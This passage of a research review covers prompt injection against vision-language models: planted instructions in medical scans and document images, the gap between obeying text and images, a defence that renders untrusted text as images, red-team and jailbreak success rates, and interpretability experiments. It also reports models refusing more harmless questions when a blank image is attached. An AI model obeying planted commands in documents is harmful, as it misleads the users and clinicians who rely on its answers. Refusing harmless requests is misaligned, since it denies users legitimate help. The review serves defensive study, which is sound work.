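The researchers used 18 medical images, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin, all showing confirmed cancers. They put the instruction in the user's prompt, in the image itself or in an earlier image. The table shows the share of answers that missed the cancer, with all three placements combined.

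| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

In some images, the instruction was dark grey on near-black, with a contrast ratio of about 1.13 to 1. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, this text worked about as well as high-contrast text. On Claude 3 Opus, the low contrast cut the miss rate from 69% to 14%, probably because the model often couldn't read the text.

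The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to follow the highest ethical standards. This cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly protect the other three models. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and check the first answer didn't help those three either. Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms.

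Testing false text in both directions avoids this problem. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) took ten surgical clips with visible bleeding and ten without, and added a caption to each that said the opposite of what the clip showed.

| Model | Bleeding: accuracy without caption | Bleeding: with false caption | No bleeding: accuracy without caption | No bleeding: with false caption |
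|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

Ten clips per group are too few for precise rates, but Qwen2.5-VL's drop on clips without bleeding is too large to be noise. A caption designed to look like information from the surgical equipment misled o4-mini-high as often as the plain caption did, but had less effect on the other models.

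The researchers then prompted the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether there was bleeding. With the false caption, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The intermediate answers were often wrong too, which the researchers take as evidence that the caption disrupts perception. But the models may have accepted the caption first, then described the blood to match it, since written reasoning doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer.

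### When a model should trust the words

Words are often the best evidence in a picture. White tablets can look alike, so anyone who wants to know what is in a medicine bottle should read the label. Suppose a bottle contains either drug A or drug B. If the tablets' appearance and the label provide independent evidence, the odds that it contains A are

prior odds × *P*(appearance | A)/*P*(appearance | B) × *P*(label | A)/*P*(label | B).

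If the two drugs are equally common and look identical, the first two terms are 1. If pharmacies mislabel one bottle in 1,000 as the other drug, an "A" label multiplies the odds of drug A by 999, and a model should follow the label. But an apple's appearance is overwhelming evidence that it isn't an iPod, and people stick notes on things for many reasons.

The calculation changes if an attacker chose the label. An attacker who wants the bottle to pass as A will write "A" whatever is inside, so the last term is 1 and the label gives no evidence about the contents. The image may look the same whether or not an attacker chose the label, so a model needs information about where the text came from, which the application may have to supply.

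This makes some of the results above harder to interpret. A doctor who receives a scan with a colleague's report on it would normally give the report some weight, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the models raised a false alarm on every tumour-free scan, which suggests they gave the image almost no weight.

A fair test needs true labels as well as false ones. SCAM and the oncology study use only misleading text, so a model that ignored all writing would be unaffected by the attacks, even though it couldn't identify a drug from the label on its bottle. The test should include objects that can be identified only by their labels. It should also ask the model to transcribe the words separately, to show whether it resisted them or just failed to read them. Each question should specify whether it is about the object or the writing, and the model should be able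 to give an answer such as "a clock beside a note that says taxi" instead of having to choose between "clock" and "taxi".

SCAM provides some evidence that a model can resist misleading words without losing the ability to read. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models improved results both on the handwritten notes and on tests of reading text in images.

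## Experiments that give the same instruction as text and as an image

The *modality gap* is the difference between how often a model follows an instruction given as text and how often it follows the same instruction given as an image. Other researchers, including van Sprang, Samson and colleagues in *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), use the term for the separation between image and text vectors inside a model. Users rarely choose which form the model gets. Depending on the software, it may receive the clerk's invoice as stored characters, an OCR transcript or a picture of the page.

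### One command in three forms

Liu and colleagues, who compared OCR transcripts with page images (see the first section), also gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original text. The planted commands told the model either to add a marker (a string that appears nowhere else in the document) after its answer, or to put the marker and the answer on one line in a set format. The system prompt, which carries the developer's instructions, described the document as untrusted, and the user asked an ordinary question about it. The table covers the 89 documents with a usable result in every form.

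| What the model received | Commands carried out |
|---|---|
| Original text | 70.96% |
| OCR transcript of the page image | 41.80% |
| Page image | 1.11% |

The model followed commands far more often in the OCR transcript than in the image it came from, even though OCR can only lose information. The 29-point drop from the original text to the transcript is harder to explain, since correcting the OCR errors inside the commands recovered only about 3 points. Those corrections mainly helped the model copy the marker exactly. Errors elsewhere in the transcript or changes in layout may have contributed to the drop.

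A company's use of OCR on invoices before passing them to a model like this one would therefore make planted commands much more dangerous, even if the transcript had no errors.

### Conflicting instructions

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the text or the image when the two give conflicting instructions. They wrote 21 pairs of instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", or to answer in French or German. In each trial, one instruction was text and the other was in an image. They tried both instructions in each form, put the text before or after the image, and ran every combination five times, which made 420 trials for each of six models.

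Every model followed the text more often than the image, from about twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. The Kimi-K2.6 ratio is imprecise because, with 420 trials, only one response could have followed the image, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio. The models nearly always followed an instruction given alone, whether as text or as an image, so unreadable images don't explain the preference for text.

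*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models often favoured the image over the text when the evidence contradicted facts they had learned in training. The preference varied with the model, the dataset and the order of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested which instruction a model obeys, so their results are weak evidence about which of two conflicting invoice totals it would accept.

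### Rendering untrusted text as an image

Zhang and colleagues used the gap to build a defence called Pictionary. The application draws all untrusted text as black letters on a white background and gives the model the picture instead of the characters. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain text. The model can still read a planted command, because the defence doesn't try to detect or remove attacks, but it should be less likely to obey it.

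If the invoice's text layer contains a line in white letters, this method draws that line in black, like the rest of the text. The original page image would not have shown the line, but it would have let the supplier control how the rest of the page looks.

The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user asks the model to summarize a document and answer three questions about it, while a command in the middle of the document tells the model to use an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money. Any attempt to use that tool counts as a success for the attacker. AgentDojo tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. The command is in something that a program returns, such as an e-mail, and the attack counts as a success only if it achieves the attacker's exact goal.

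The attacker had seven fixed wordings. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of them worked.

| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0% | 14.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
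| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

Rendering the instruction as an image never helped the attacker, and it stopped every DirectInject attack on the Claude and GPT models. The last four models still followed the instruction often enough to be unsafe without other protection.

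Misread digits could make the AgentDojo attack success rates for images look too low, because a transfer to a wrongly copied account number counts as a failed attack. Also counting attempts with incorrect details raised these rates by at most 6.2 points, so most of the reduction must have another cause.

### Attacks designed with the defence in place

Fixed wordings are a weak test, because an attacker who meets a defence will try something else. Zhang and colleagues used three stronger methods. In the first, a program used trial and error to learn short endings to add to an attack. In the second, a language model proposed whole attacks and revised them based on the results. In the third, seven human experts spent 144 hours attacking four of the models, at a cost of about $20,000. The experts could see each model's answers and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked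 on at least one model, either as text or as an image.

The researchers then pooled the attacks found by all three methods and replayed them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A task counted as compromised if any attack in the pool worked on it.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
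| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 depend on a system prompt that told the agent to act without asking for clarification. With the default prompt, the researchers report no successful attacks, even when the instruction was given as text.

There is no good evidence that rendering helped GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 against these attacks, because the reduction for each model amounts to a single task out of 42. The paper says that every model faced 45 tasks, but the percentages for the Claude and GPT models fit only a total of 42, the number that the human testers attempted. The human testers' attacks account for all the compromised tasks on both models, so using only the automated methods would have made the models look safer than they were.

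Attackers did better when they knew their text would be drawn as an image. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on DirectInject, endings learned for text attacks worked 92.9% of the time as text and 14.3% when drawn as images. Endings learned against images worked 56.1% of the time. The searches also missed some good attacks. On AgentDojo, a language model searched for attacks on GPT-5.4 mini. The best attack from its search against images worked in 4.0% of cases, but one it had found for text worked in 21.3% when drawn as an image. A longer search would probably raise the image rates.

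Zhang and colleagues also compared rendering with three existing filters, using three attack wordings on DirectInject. Against GPT-5.4 mini, the attacks succeeded in 82.1% of cases without a defence, 32.1% with the best filter and 3.6% with rendering. The comparison may overstate rendering's advantage, because the researchers didn't design separate attacks for each defence. When they pooled all their automated attacks on the same model and benchmark, the success rate against rendering was 17.8%.

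### What rendering costs

Success rates fell only slightly on most tasks. On 164 simulated customer-service tasks with no attack, they fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points across three models. But putting long tool outputs into one tall image cut Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 90% to 14%, largely because the service rejected such images. Dividing the text into pages raised it to 99%.

The researchers also tested the models on a harder task, solving 100 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with either form of input, but with images instead of text, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. Differences of 9 or 10 tasks in 100 could be partly chance, but the records of the models' edits suggest that images did make the work harder. To change a line of code, the model had to quote the existing text exactly, and one missing underscore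 was enough to make the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the program couldn't find the quoted text rose from 0.8% with text to 37.4% with images. The models could try again after a failed edit, which probably explains why they still completed most of the tasks they had solved from text.

The same weakness could affect invoices. In a transcription test on AgentDojo pages, Haiku got 99.4% of all words right, but only 92.7% of those containing a digit or part of an e-mail or web address. Many of the study's errors were in long numbers, where models miscounted zeros or repeated a group of digits. So a clerk could be protected from a planted command and still get the wrong account number. The application could avoid this by using ordinary software to check the number against the stored text.

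Rendering also raised the models' price per task by 26 to 55%, because an image usually takes many more tokens than a short text.

### Why models might obey text more readily

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from *instruction tuning*, in which developers take a language model trained to continue text (a *base model*) and train it to answer requests. These requests are mostly text, while images usually appear as something to describe or answer questions about. A model could therefore learn to follow commands given as text but treat commands shown in images as content.

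To test this, they compared four base models with their tuned versions on DirectInject.

| Model | Text, base | Text, tuned | Image, base | Image, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Instruction tuning widened the gap greatly in Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B, but by only about 5 points in the other two. InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of almost 48 points before tuning. This conflicts with the researchers' claim that the gap is largely absent in base models, though their appendix acknowledges that some base models have a large one. These results suggest that tuning can enlarge the gap, but not that it is the only cause.

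In a second experiment, the researchers trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions drawn as images and paired with good answers. Image attacks then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training contained no attacks. The researchers left the vision encoders unchanged, so better letter recognition probably doesn't explain the increase. But they didn't train comparison models on text versions of the same instructions or measure how the models responded to text attacks afterwards, so they can't rule out that the training made the models more obedient in general.

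If the explanation is right, the defence will weaken as developers teach models to take instructions from screens and pictures. The training data in *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) already includes 7,192 user requests drawn as images. Training rewards the model for following a request compatible with the system prompt, and for following the system prompt when the two conflict. This may teach the model when to ignore an instruction in an image, but it also teaches it that images can contain instructions to follow.

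The effect also appears with speech. When Zhang and colleagues converted the untrusted text to speech, the success rate of attacks on GPT-Audio Mini fell from 27.3% to 1.3%. For Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus, it fell from 50.5% to 15.8%. Both models still answered most questions about the documents correctly.

### How the gap depends on the command

An average over many attacks can hide a command that works well. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of command on six models, using 191 documents. The commands told the model to add a marker, change the format, or replace its answer with a fixed phrase.

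| Model | Add marker: text | Add marker: image | Change format: text | Change format: image | Replace answer: text | Replace answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% | 5.01% | 71.72% | 11.35% | 98.73% | 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% | 0% | 72.12% | 0% | 29.53% | 1.12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% | 0% | 5.11% | 0% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% | 47.27% | 97.85% | 59.79% | 30.57% | 0.24% |
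| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% | 4.48% | 61.63% | 1.92% | 0.24% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% | 0.61% | 89.26% | 6.69% | 3.60% | 0% |

Qwen seems well protected against commands to add the marker, but it replaced the answer in 78% of cases when the command to do so was in an image. Gemini often added the marker but almost never replaced the answer. Testing only one kind of command could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about either model. Replacement resembles the supplier's attack on the clerk, where the model reports that the invoice is already approved instead of answering the question.

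The position and wording of the command also matter. In the experiments above, the command was within the document's text. Another test, on 90 documents, put it on a separate page and linked it to the user's question. Qwen then added a requested phrase correctly in 51% of cases from images. It formatted its answer as requested in 74% of cases from images and 69% from text, so the earlier gap for formatting had disappeared. Since page and wording changed together, this test can't show which mattered more. In a separate test of replacement commands, repeating the user's question in the command raised success by 18 to 30 points over generic wording.

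Larger type and higher-resolution pages made attacks more successful. Enlarging the font from 20 to 32 pixels raised the success rate of replacement commands on Qwen by more than 25 percentage points, as did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Lower-resolution images would reduce the risk, but at the lowest resolution Qwen's score on ordinary questions fell from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

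### Several attempts

A low success rate offers less protection if the attacker can try again. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.15, eight independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because if one wording fails on a document, similar wordings may fail too.

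Liu and colleagues wrote 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 documents, and then tried the best ones in order on 60 others. After one attempt, Qwen's success rate for adding text was 37 percentage points lower when the command was in an image than when it was in text. After eight attempts, the difference was 3 points. For formatting, at least one of the eight attempts worked on every document, both from images and from text. Gemini's results were similar for these two commands, but replacement commands were still less effective from images. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between images and text remained significant for every command, regardless of the number of attempts.

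These attacks came from a short fixed list, so they took far less effort than the human testing by Zhang and colleagues. The results for GPT-5-nano show that some models' protection can withstand repeated attempts, but they don't show how well that protection would work against a skilled attacker.

### Questions that combine evidence

Rendering text as an image can make an answer worse even when it stops an attack. On the original questions, Liu and colleagues found that models given images kept 93 to 102% of their text score. The researchers then wrote questions that required two separate passages. For the invoice, one such question might be whether a discount in the footer applies to the goods in the table. On these questions, Qwen's score fell from 59.2 with text to 36.7 with images, and GPT-5-nano's fell from 86.7 to 77.5. The scores of Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini and GLM did not fall.

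*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for Qwen's loss. In its tests, models that received a problem as an image often gave much shorter answers and skipped the intermediate steps. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of school arithmetic problems when they were given as text, but 39.6% when the problem was in an image and the instruction was text. When it transcribed the image and then solved the transcript in a separate run, it scored 94.8%. With real scientific papers, models often did as well or better on images as on text, so the loss depends on the task and the page.

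Liu and colleagues found that the same model carried out many more planted commands from a transcript than from an image, so transcribing images first to improve reasoning can weaken protection. A developer who wants both could instead train the model to reason properly from images, as Sun and colleagues did, but their study didn't test whether this training affects how often the model follows planted commands.

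The problem extends beyond long calculations. Van Sprang and colleagues gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of both. Even when a model transcribed the image correctly, it often gave different answers to the three versions. The most consistent model gave matching answers on 91% of questions, and the least consistent on 7%.

### Reading a command without obeying it

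Difficulty reading commands in images doesn't explain most of the gap, although the models' poor performance on some questions suggests it could play a part. Besides the GPT-5-nano results described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini could transcribe 91% of the commands to add a marker from images but carried out 38%. For formatting commands, it could transcribe 98% and carried out 58%. It transcribed 96% of the replacement commands and followed none of them.

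When commands to add a marker were shown as images, Qwen transcribed 67% of them but obeyed none. When the researchers rewrote the command as a neutral description containing the same marker, Qwen didn't add the marker, whether the description was given as text or as an image. So the marker's presence alone didn't cause Qwen to add it.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model tested could report text added to a photograph of a tiger, but only the larger ones followed instructions in that text. More capable models can therefore be easier to attack this way.

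The results for type size show that legibility still matters, but a model may read enough of a command to act on it without being able to copy it exactly. Liu and colleagues also changed Qwen's internal calculations to find out how it represents a command given as text and as an image, which provides evidence that transcription tests cannot.

### Why images can also weaken refusals

These findings seem to contradict research on jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to help with something harmful. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks in which images made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. In FigStep, harmful requests drawn as images succeeded 82.5% of the time on open models. In MM-SafetyBench, adding images raised the success rate from 5% to 77%.

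Refusing a harmful request and obeying an instruction are different behaviours, and an image can weaken both. Let *o* be the probability that a model treats some words as a request to act on, and *r* the probability that it refuses a harmful request once it does. A harmful request then succeeds with probability

*o*(1 − *r*).

In an invented example, a model always acts on text (*o* = 100%) unless it refuses, and it refuses 90% of harmful requests (*r* = 90%), so 10% succeed. If drawing the request as an image cuts *o* to 50% and *r* to 40%, success rises to 30%. If *o* falls to 10% instead, with *r* still at 40%, success falls to 6%. The model has no reason to refuse an instruction to add a harmless line, so only the fall in *o* matters, and the image protects the user by making the model less likely to follow the instruction.

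Jailbreak tests also tend to keep *o* high. Balakrishnan and colleagues, for example, explicitly told the models to follow the instructions in the image, whereas the clerk doesn't tell the assistant to obey the invoice. The difference matters because, as described earlier, Gemini carried out every command in the page images once the user permitted it.

Even with that instruction, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the same 1,000 harmful requests succeeded more often as text than as images on some models. The success rate was 35.6% for text and at most 7.7% for images on GPT-4o, and 46.6% for text and 21.6% for images on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference was smaller on Mistral-Large-3 (85.0% and 75.5%) and negligible on Qwen3-VL-4B. Some of the attacks contained strings of characters computed to affect a model's text processing, which may lose their effect when shown as an image. On GPT-4o,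 the success rate of these attacks fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images. But ordinary jailbreak prompts were also less effective as images on both GPT-4o and Claude.

Results for refusal are mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten open models harmful requests as text and the same requests drawn as images, with the images accompanied by a neutral question asking how to perform the activity shown. Eight models refused the image versions less often, by up to 18 percentage points, and two refused them slightly more often. The neutral question may also have affected the results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drawing the request as an image.

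Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank picture to 100 harmless questions that sounded risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the picture and 63% with it. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. On harmful requests, the blank picture reduced attack success by 5 to 18 points, though it increased attack success on two open models.

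A study that compares a harmful request as text with the same request as an image should therefore include a third condition, the text with a blank image attached. Otherwise, some of the difference may come from the presence of an image. This effect can't explain the preference for text in the 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, because all of those trials included an image. But it could be a problem for the rendering defence, because users who ask innocent questions on sensitive subjects may get more refusals.

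### Content that is already an image

Rendering text as an image protects text that the application can convert before the model sees it. Zhang and colleagues state that it offers no protection for scanned PDFs, screenshots or other content that arrives as an image. For example, a command planted in a scanned invoice is already in the image form that rendering would produce.

A scan may be more dangerous than rendered text, because the supplier controls its appearance. When an application draws extracted text itself, it sets every line in the same plain type and discards any changes the supplier made to the original pixels. In a scan, the supplier can use large type, put the command on its own page or add an adversarial perturbation. The low image rates for rendered text may therefore not hold for scans.

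Uploading a PDF directly can also undo the defence. Several services give the model both the page images and the extracted text, as described in the first section, so a planted command would still arrive as text. To use rendering as a defence, the application has to create the images itself and send only those.

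## Studies of how text in images acts inside a model

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter its internal computations while it processes a page and see how the answer changes. Such experiments can help explain how text in an image affects the output and why models follow commands in images less often than commands in text. They require open models, and the vision-language models in this section have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger commercial models.

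### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

The language model inside a vision-language model keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. A position can hold a visual token from the page or a token from the user's question. Each layer, or round of calculation, adds its results to the numbers in every list, and the running total is called the *residual stream*.

Attention heads, introduced in the first section, move information between positions. A head gives each position it can use a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If *αⱼ* is the weight on position *j* and *vⱼ* is the information the head takes from there (its *value*), the head collects

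Σ *αⱼvⱼ*.

For example, when a model transcribing an invoice total of 7,000 reaches the 7, an attention head might put most of its weight on the image patch that shows that digit.

Researchers can study this process with *activation patching*, which copies internal states from one run of the model into another. Suppose two invoices differ only in the total. A researcher saves the internal states at some positions while the model processes the first invoice, then inserts them while it processes the second. If the model's answer moves towards the first total, the copied states carried information about it.

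Researchers can also block attention between two groups of positions by setting the attention weights from one group to the other to zero, so that no information can pass directly between them.

Researchers can also switch off a head, which is called *ablation*. This shows whether the model needs the head, but not what the head does. Comparing the result with switching off randomly chosen heads helps rule out general damage to the model as the cause. Patching gives stronger evidence when it produces a specific new behaviour, because random damage is unlikely to do that.

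### OCR heads

Baek and colleagues looked for the attention heads that retrieve words from images. They hid a passkey or a sentence in a long text, drew the text as 2 to 12 images, and asked the model to find the hidden part. A head scored each time the model wrote a correct token while the head's largest attention weight was on a patch showing the answer. They classed heads that scored high enough across 1,200 trials as OCR heads. They used the same procedure on ordinary text to find *retrieval heads*, which copy words from text.

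They then masked the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind and, as a control, 20 random heads. The table shows word-overlap scores out of 100 on DocVQA, which uses document images, and Natural Questions, which uses text.

| Model and test | Nothing masked | OCR heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
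| InternVL2-8B, images | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, text | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

Masking the OCR heads hurt both models on images but barely affected them on text. Masking the retrieval heads hurt Qwen on both text and images, so OCR and text retrieval do not rely on fully separate heads in that model. In InternVL2, masking the retrieval heads made no difference on Natural Questions but cut the score on HotpotQA, a second text test, from 35.8 to 25.7.

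Characters with similar shapes tended to activate the same OCR heads. In Qwen, "1" and "i" shared four of their five strongest heads.

### Reading as a form of copying

Baek and colleagues concluded that OCR heads are a distinct group, but Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, concluded that models read images largely with heads they already use to copy text. The team identified OCR heads while Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B transcribed whole passages, tables and formulas, and identified copying heads separately with ordinary text. For each task, 13 to 17 of the top 20 OCR heads were also among the top 20 copying heads.

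The two teams disagree partly because they measured overlap differently. Baek and colleagues' overlaps of 35% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 13% for InternVL2-8B, given in the first section, are shares of all the heads in either group. By that measure, the 2B Qwen2-VL model's overlap for reading passages is 12 of 32 heads, or 37.5%, close to the figure for the 7B version, even though 12 of its 13 OCR heads are also copying heads. The figure is low because the model has 31 copying heads, most of which aren't OCR heads. InternVL2's lower overlap is better evidence of separation, and Huangfu and colleagues did not test that family.

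Ablation also suggests that Qwen2-VL-2B uses the same heads to transcribe text in images and to retrieve ordinary text. Switching off its top 20 copying heads raised the edit distance of its transcripts from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is a perfect match. Switching off its top 20 OCR heads for passages cut its score for retrieving ordinary text from 0.91 to 0.36. Switching off the shared heads lowered the model's accuracy at saying whether an object was in a picture by at most 0.56 percentage points, not significantly more than switching off random heads, so the shared heads aren't simply important for vision in general.

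The evidence from Qwen3-VL-2B is weaker. Switching off its top 20 OCR heads didn't change text retrieval, whether the heads were identified on passages, tables or formulas. Switching off 27 heads lowered the retrieval score from 1.00 to 0.97 for heads identified on passages, 0.41 for those identified on tables and 0.34 for those identified on formulas.

Huangfu and colleagues then used patching to test what information the shared heads carry. They made pairs of images that differed in one character. In one pair, the first image showed a score of 3 and the second a score of 8. While Qwen2-VL-2B processed the first image, they kept the heads' attention weights and replaced only the values from the patches showing the digit with those from the second image. The odds of the model writing 8 rather than 3 rose from about 1 in 144,000 to 1 in 850.

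Across 184 pairs of text images, patching the shared heads shifted the log of these odds by 4.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for random heads in the same layers. So the shared heads carry information about which character is on the page. But they can't be the only route for that information, because patching them never changed the character the model wrote.

In another control, the researchers replaced values from distant patches and found almost no effect. This is weak evidence, because the two images were identical in those patches and the heads may have given them hardly any weight.

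The researchers also studied three models built for OCR. Switching off the top 20 heads in PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 raised the edit distance from 0.02 to 0.62, while switching off random heads made no real difference. Doing the same to the top 20 heads in MinerU2.5 raised it only from 0.03 to 0.07. After they trained the two Qwen models to specialise in OCR, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads for each task were the same as before.

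If reading and copying use the same attention heads, a developer can't switch off those heads to stop commands in images without also making the model worse at quoting an e-mail or a contract. These experiments measured transcription and retrieval, so they don't show which parts of a model determine whether it follows a command.

### The layers where image text becomes usable

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers where text from an image starts to affect a model's answer. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, painted out the words in copies, and recorded how the residual stream differed between the two versions. Using principal component analysis, they found that most of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

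They then removed those directions while the model answered questions about other photographs. If *h* is the list of numbers at one position and each *pᵢ* is a direction of length 1, the altered list is

*h*′ = *h* − Σ (*h* · *pᵢ*)*pᵢ*.

The experiment removes the part of the vector *h* that lies along the directions associated with text and keeps the rest. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and the only direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The table shows the layer where this removal impaired reading the most.

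| Model | Most sensitive layer | Depth in the model | Fall in reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 | 50% | 69.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 26 | 93% | 62.4 points |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 25% | 44.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 6% | 75.3 points |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing five directions at layer 17, the most sensitive layer, cut reading accuracy from 92.0% to 42.3%. As a control, the researchers painted out random boxes that contained no text and computed directions from those images. Removing these directions lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

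Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences in depth to design. Qwen3-VL feeds visual information into several early layers, while Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 receive all of it at the start. Design may influence where text becomes usable, but it doesn't determine it alone, because the 2B and 4B Qwen models share a design and peak at very different depths. The 4B model's peak also varied by test. It was at layer 18 on photographs, layer 30 on a general OCR test and layer 4 on infographics.

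The side effects also varied between models. Removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its score on spatial questions from 81.5% to 79.5% and raised its score on general questions about photographs from 75% to 76%. In the 8B model, the general score fell from 72% to 58%. In InternVL3.5, removing one direction at layer 2 lowered the spatial score from 69.2% to 25.0%.

The researchers also report that some models counted objects better without the text directions, and suggest that reading interferes with other visual processing. These gains are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For the same change at layer 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B, one table implies a gain of 4.8 points and another gives 0.2.

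They propose monitoring or altering these layers to defend against commands in images, but they did not test any attacks. Suppressing all image text might suit a robot that doesn't need to read signs, but it would prevent the clerk's assistant from reading the invoice as well as the command. The researchers also warn that their method is less reliable for dense documents, where it is hard to paint out text without disturbing the layout.

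### How a command spreads across the page

Liu and colleagues studied obedience more directly in Qwen3-VL-8B. They ran the model on documents with a planted command, then on the same documents with the command rewritten as a neutral description. They calculated the difference between the two runs' internal states at the command's position and added it to the neutral run.

In tests on 131 documents, adding this difference could make the model append a marker, change the answer's format or replace the answer, even though the document no longer contained a command. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, nor did adding the same difference elsewhere in the document. The effect was stronger for text than for images.

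Subtracting the difference from the model's internal states in runs with a real command stopped the model from obeying the command. For several commands in images, random changes of the same size also stopped it, so the subtraction alone can't show that the altered states represented the command. Adding the difference gives better evidence, because it produced the requested behaviour and the random changes never did.

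A second test used 48 documents, each containing two random codes and a command to use one of them. The researchers replaced the model's internal states at the command's position with those from a run where the command named the other code. With text, the model often switched codes, and at layer 17 it appended the other run's code in 55% of cases, about as often as it appended the right code without the replacement. With images, it almost never switched, and when the command was to format the answer, it still used the original code in 59% of cases and the other run's code in none.

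A simple classifier identified the code named in the command with 98% accuracy from the model's states at the command's position in the image. But changing that information didn't change the answer, so the model must have been getting the code from somewhere else.

To find out where, the researchers blocked attention to the command in all 36 layers of the language model, both while it processed the input and while it wrote the answer. The table shows how often the model carried out the command exactly.

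| Positions blocked | Text: append | Text: format | Image: append | Image: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.63% | 83.33% | 53.13% | 79.17% |
| Same number of other positions | 93.75% | 86.46% | 48.96% | 80.21% |
| The command | 0% | 0% | 46.88% | 76.04% |
| The whole page with the command | – | – | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for text were almost inevitable because a text token starts with information only about itself. If no other position can use the command's tokens in any layer, nothing about the command can reach the answer. The researchers conclude that other text positions hold no usable copy of the command, but the test can't show this because it also prevented such copies from forming.

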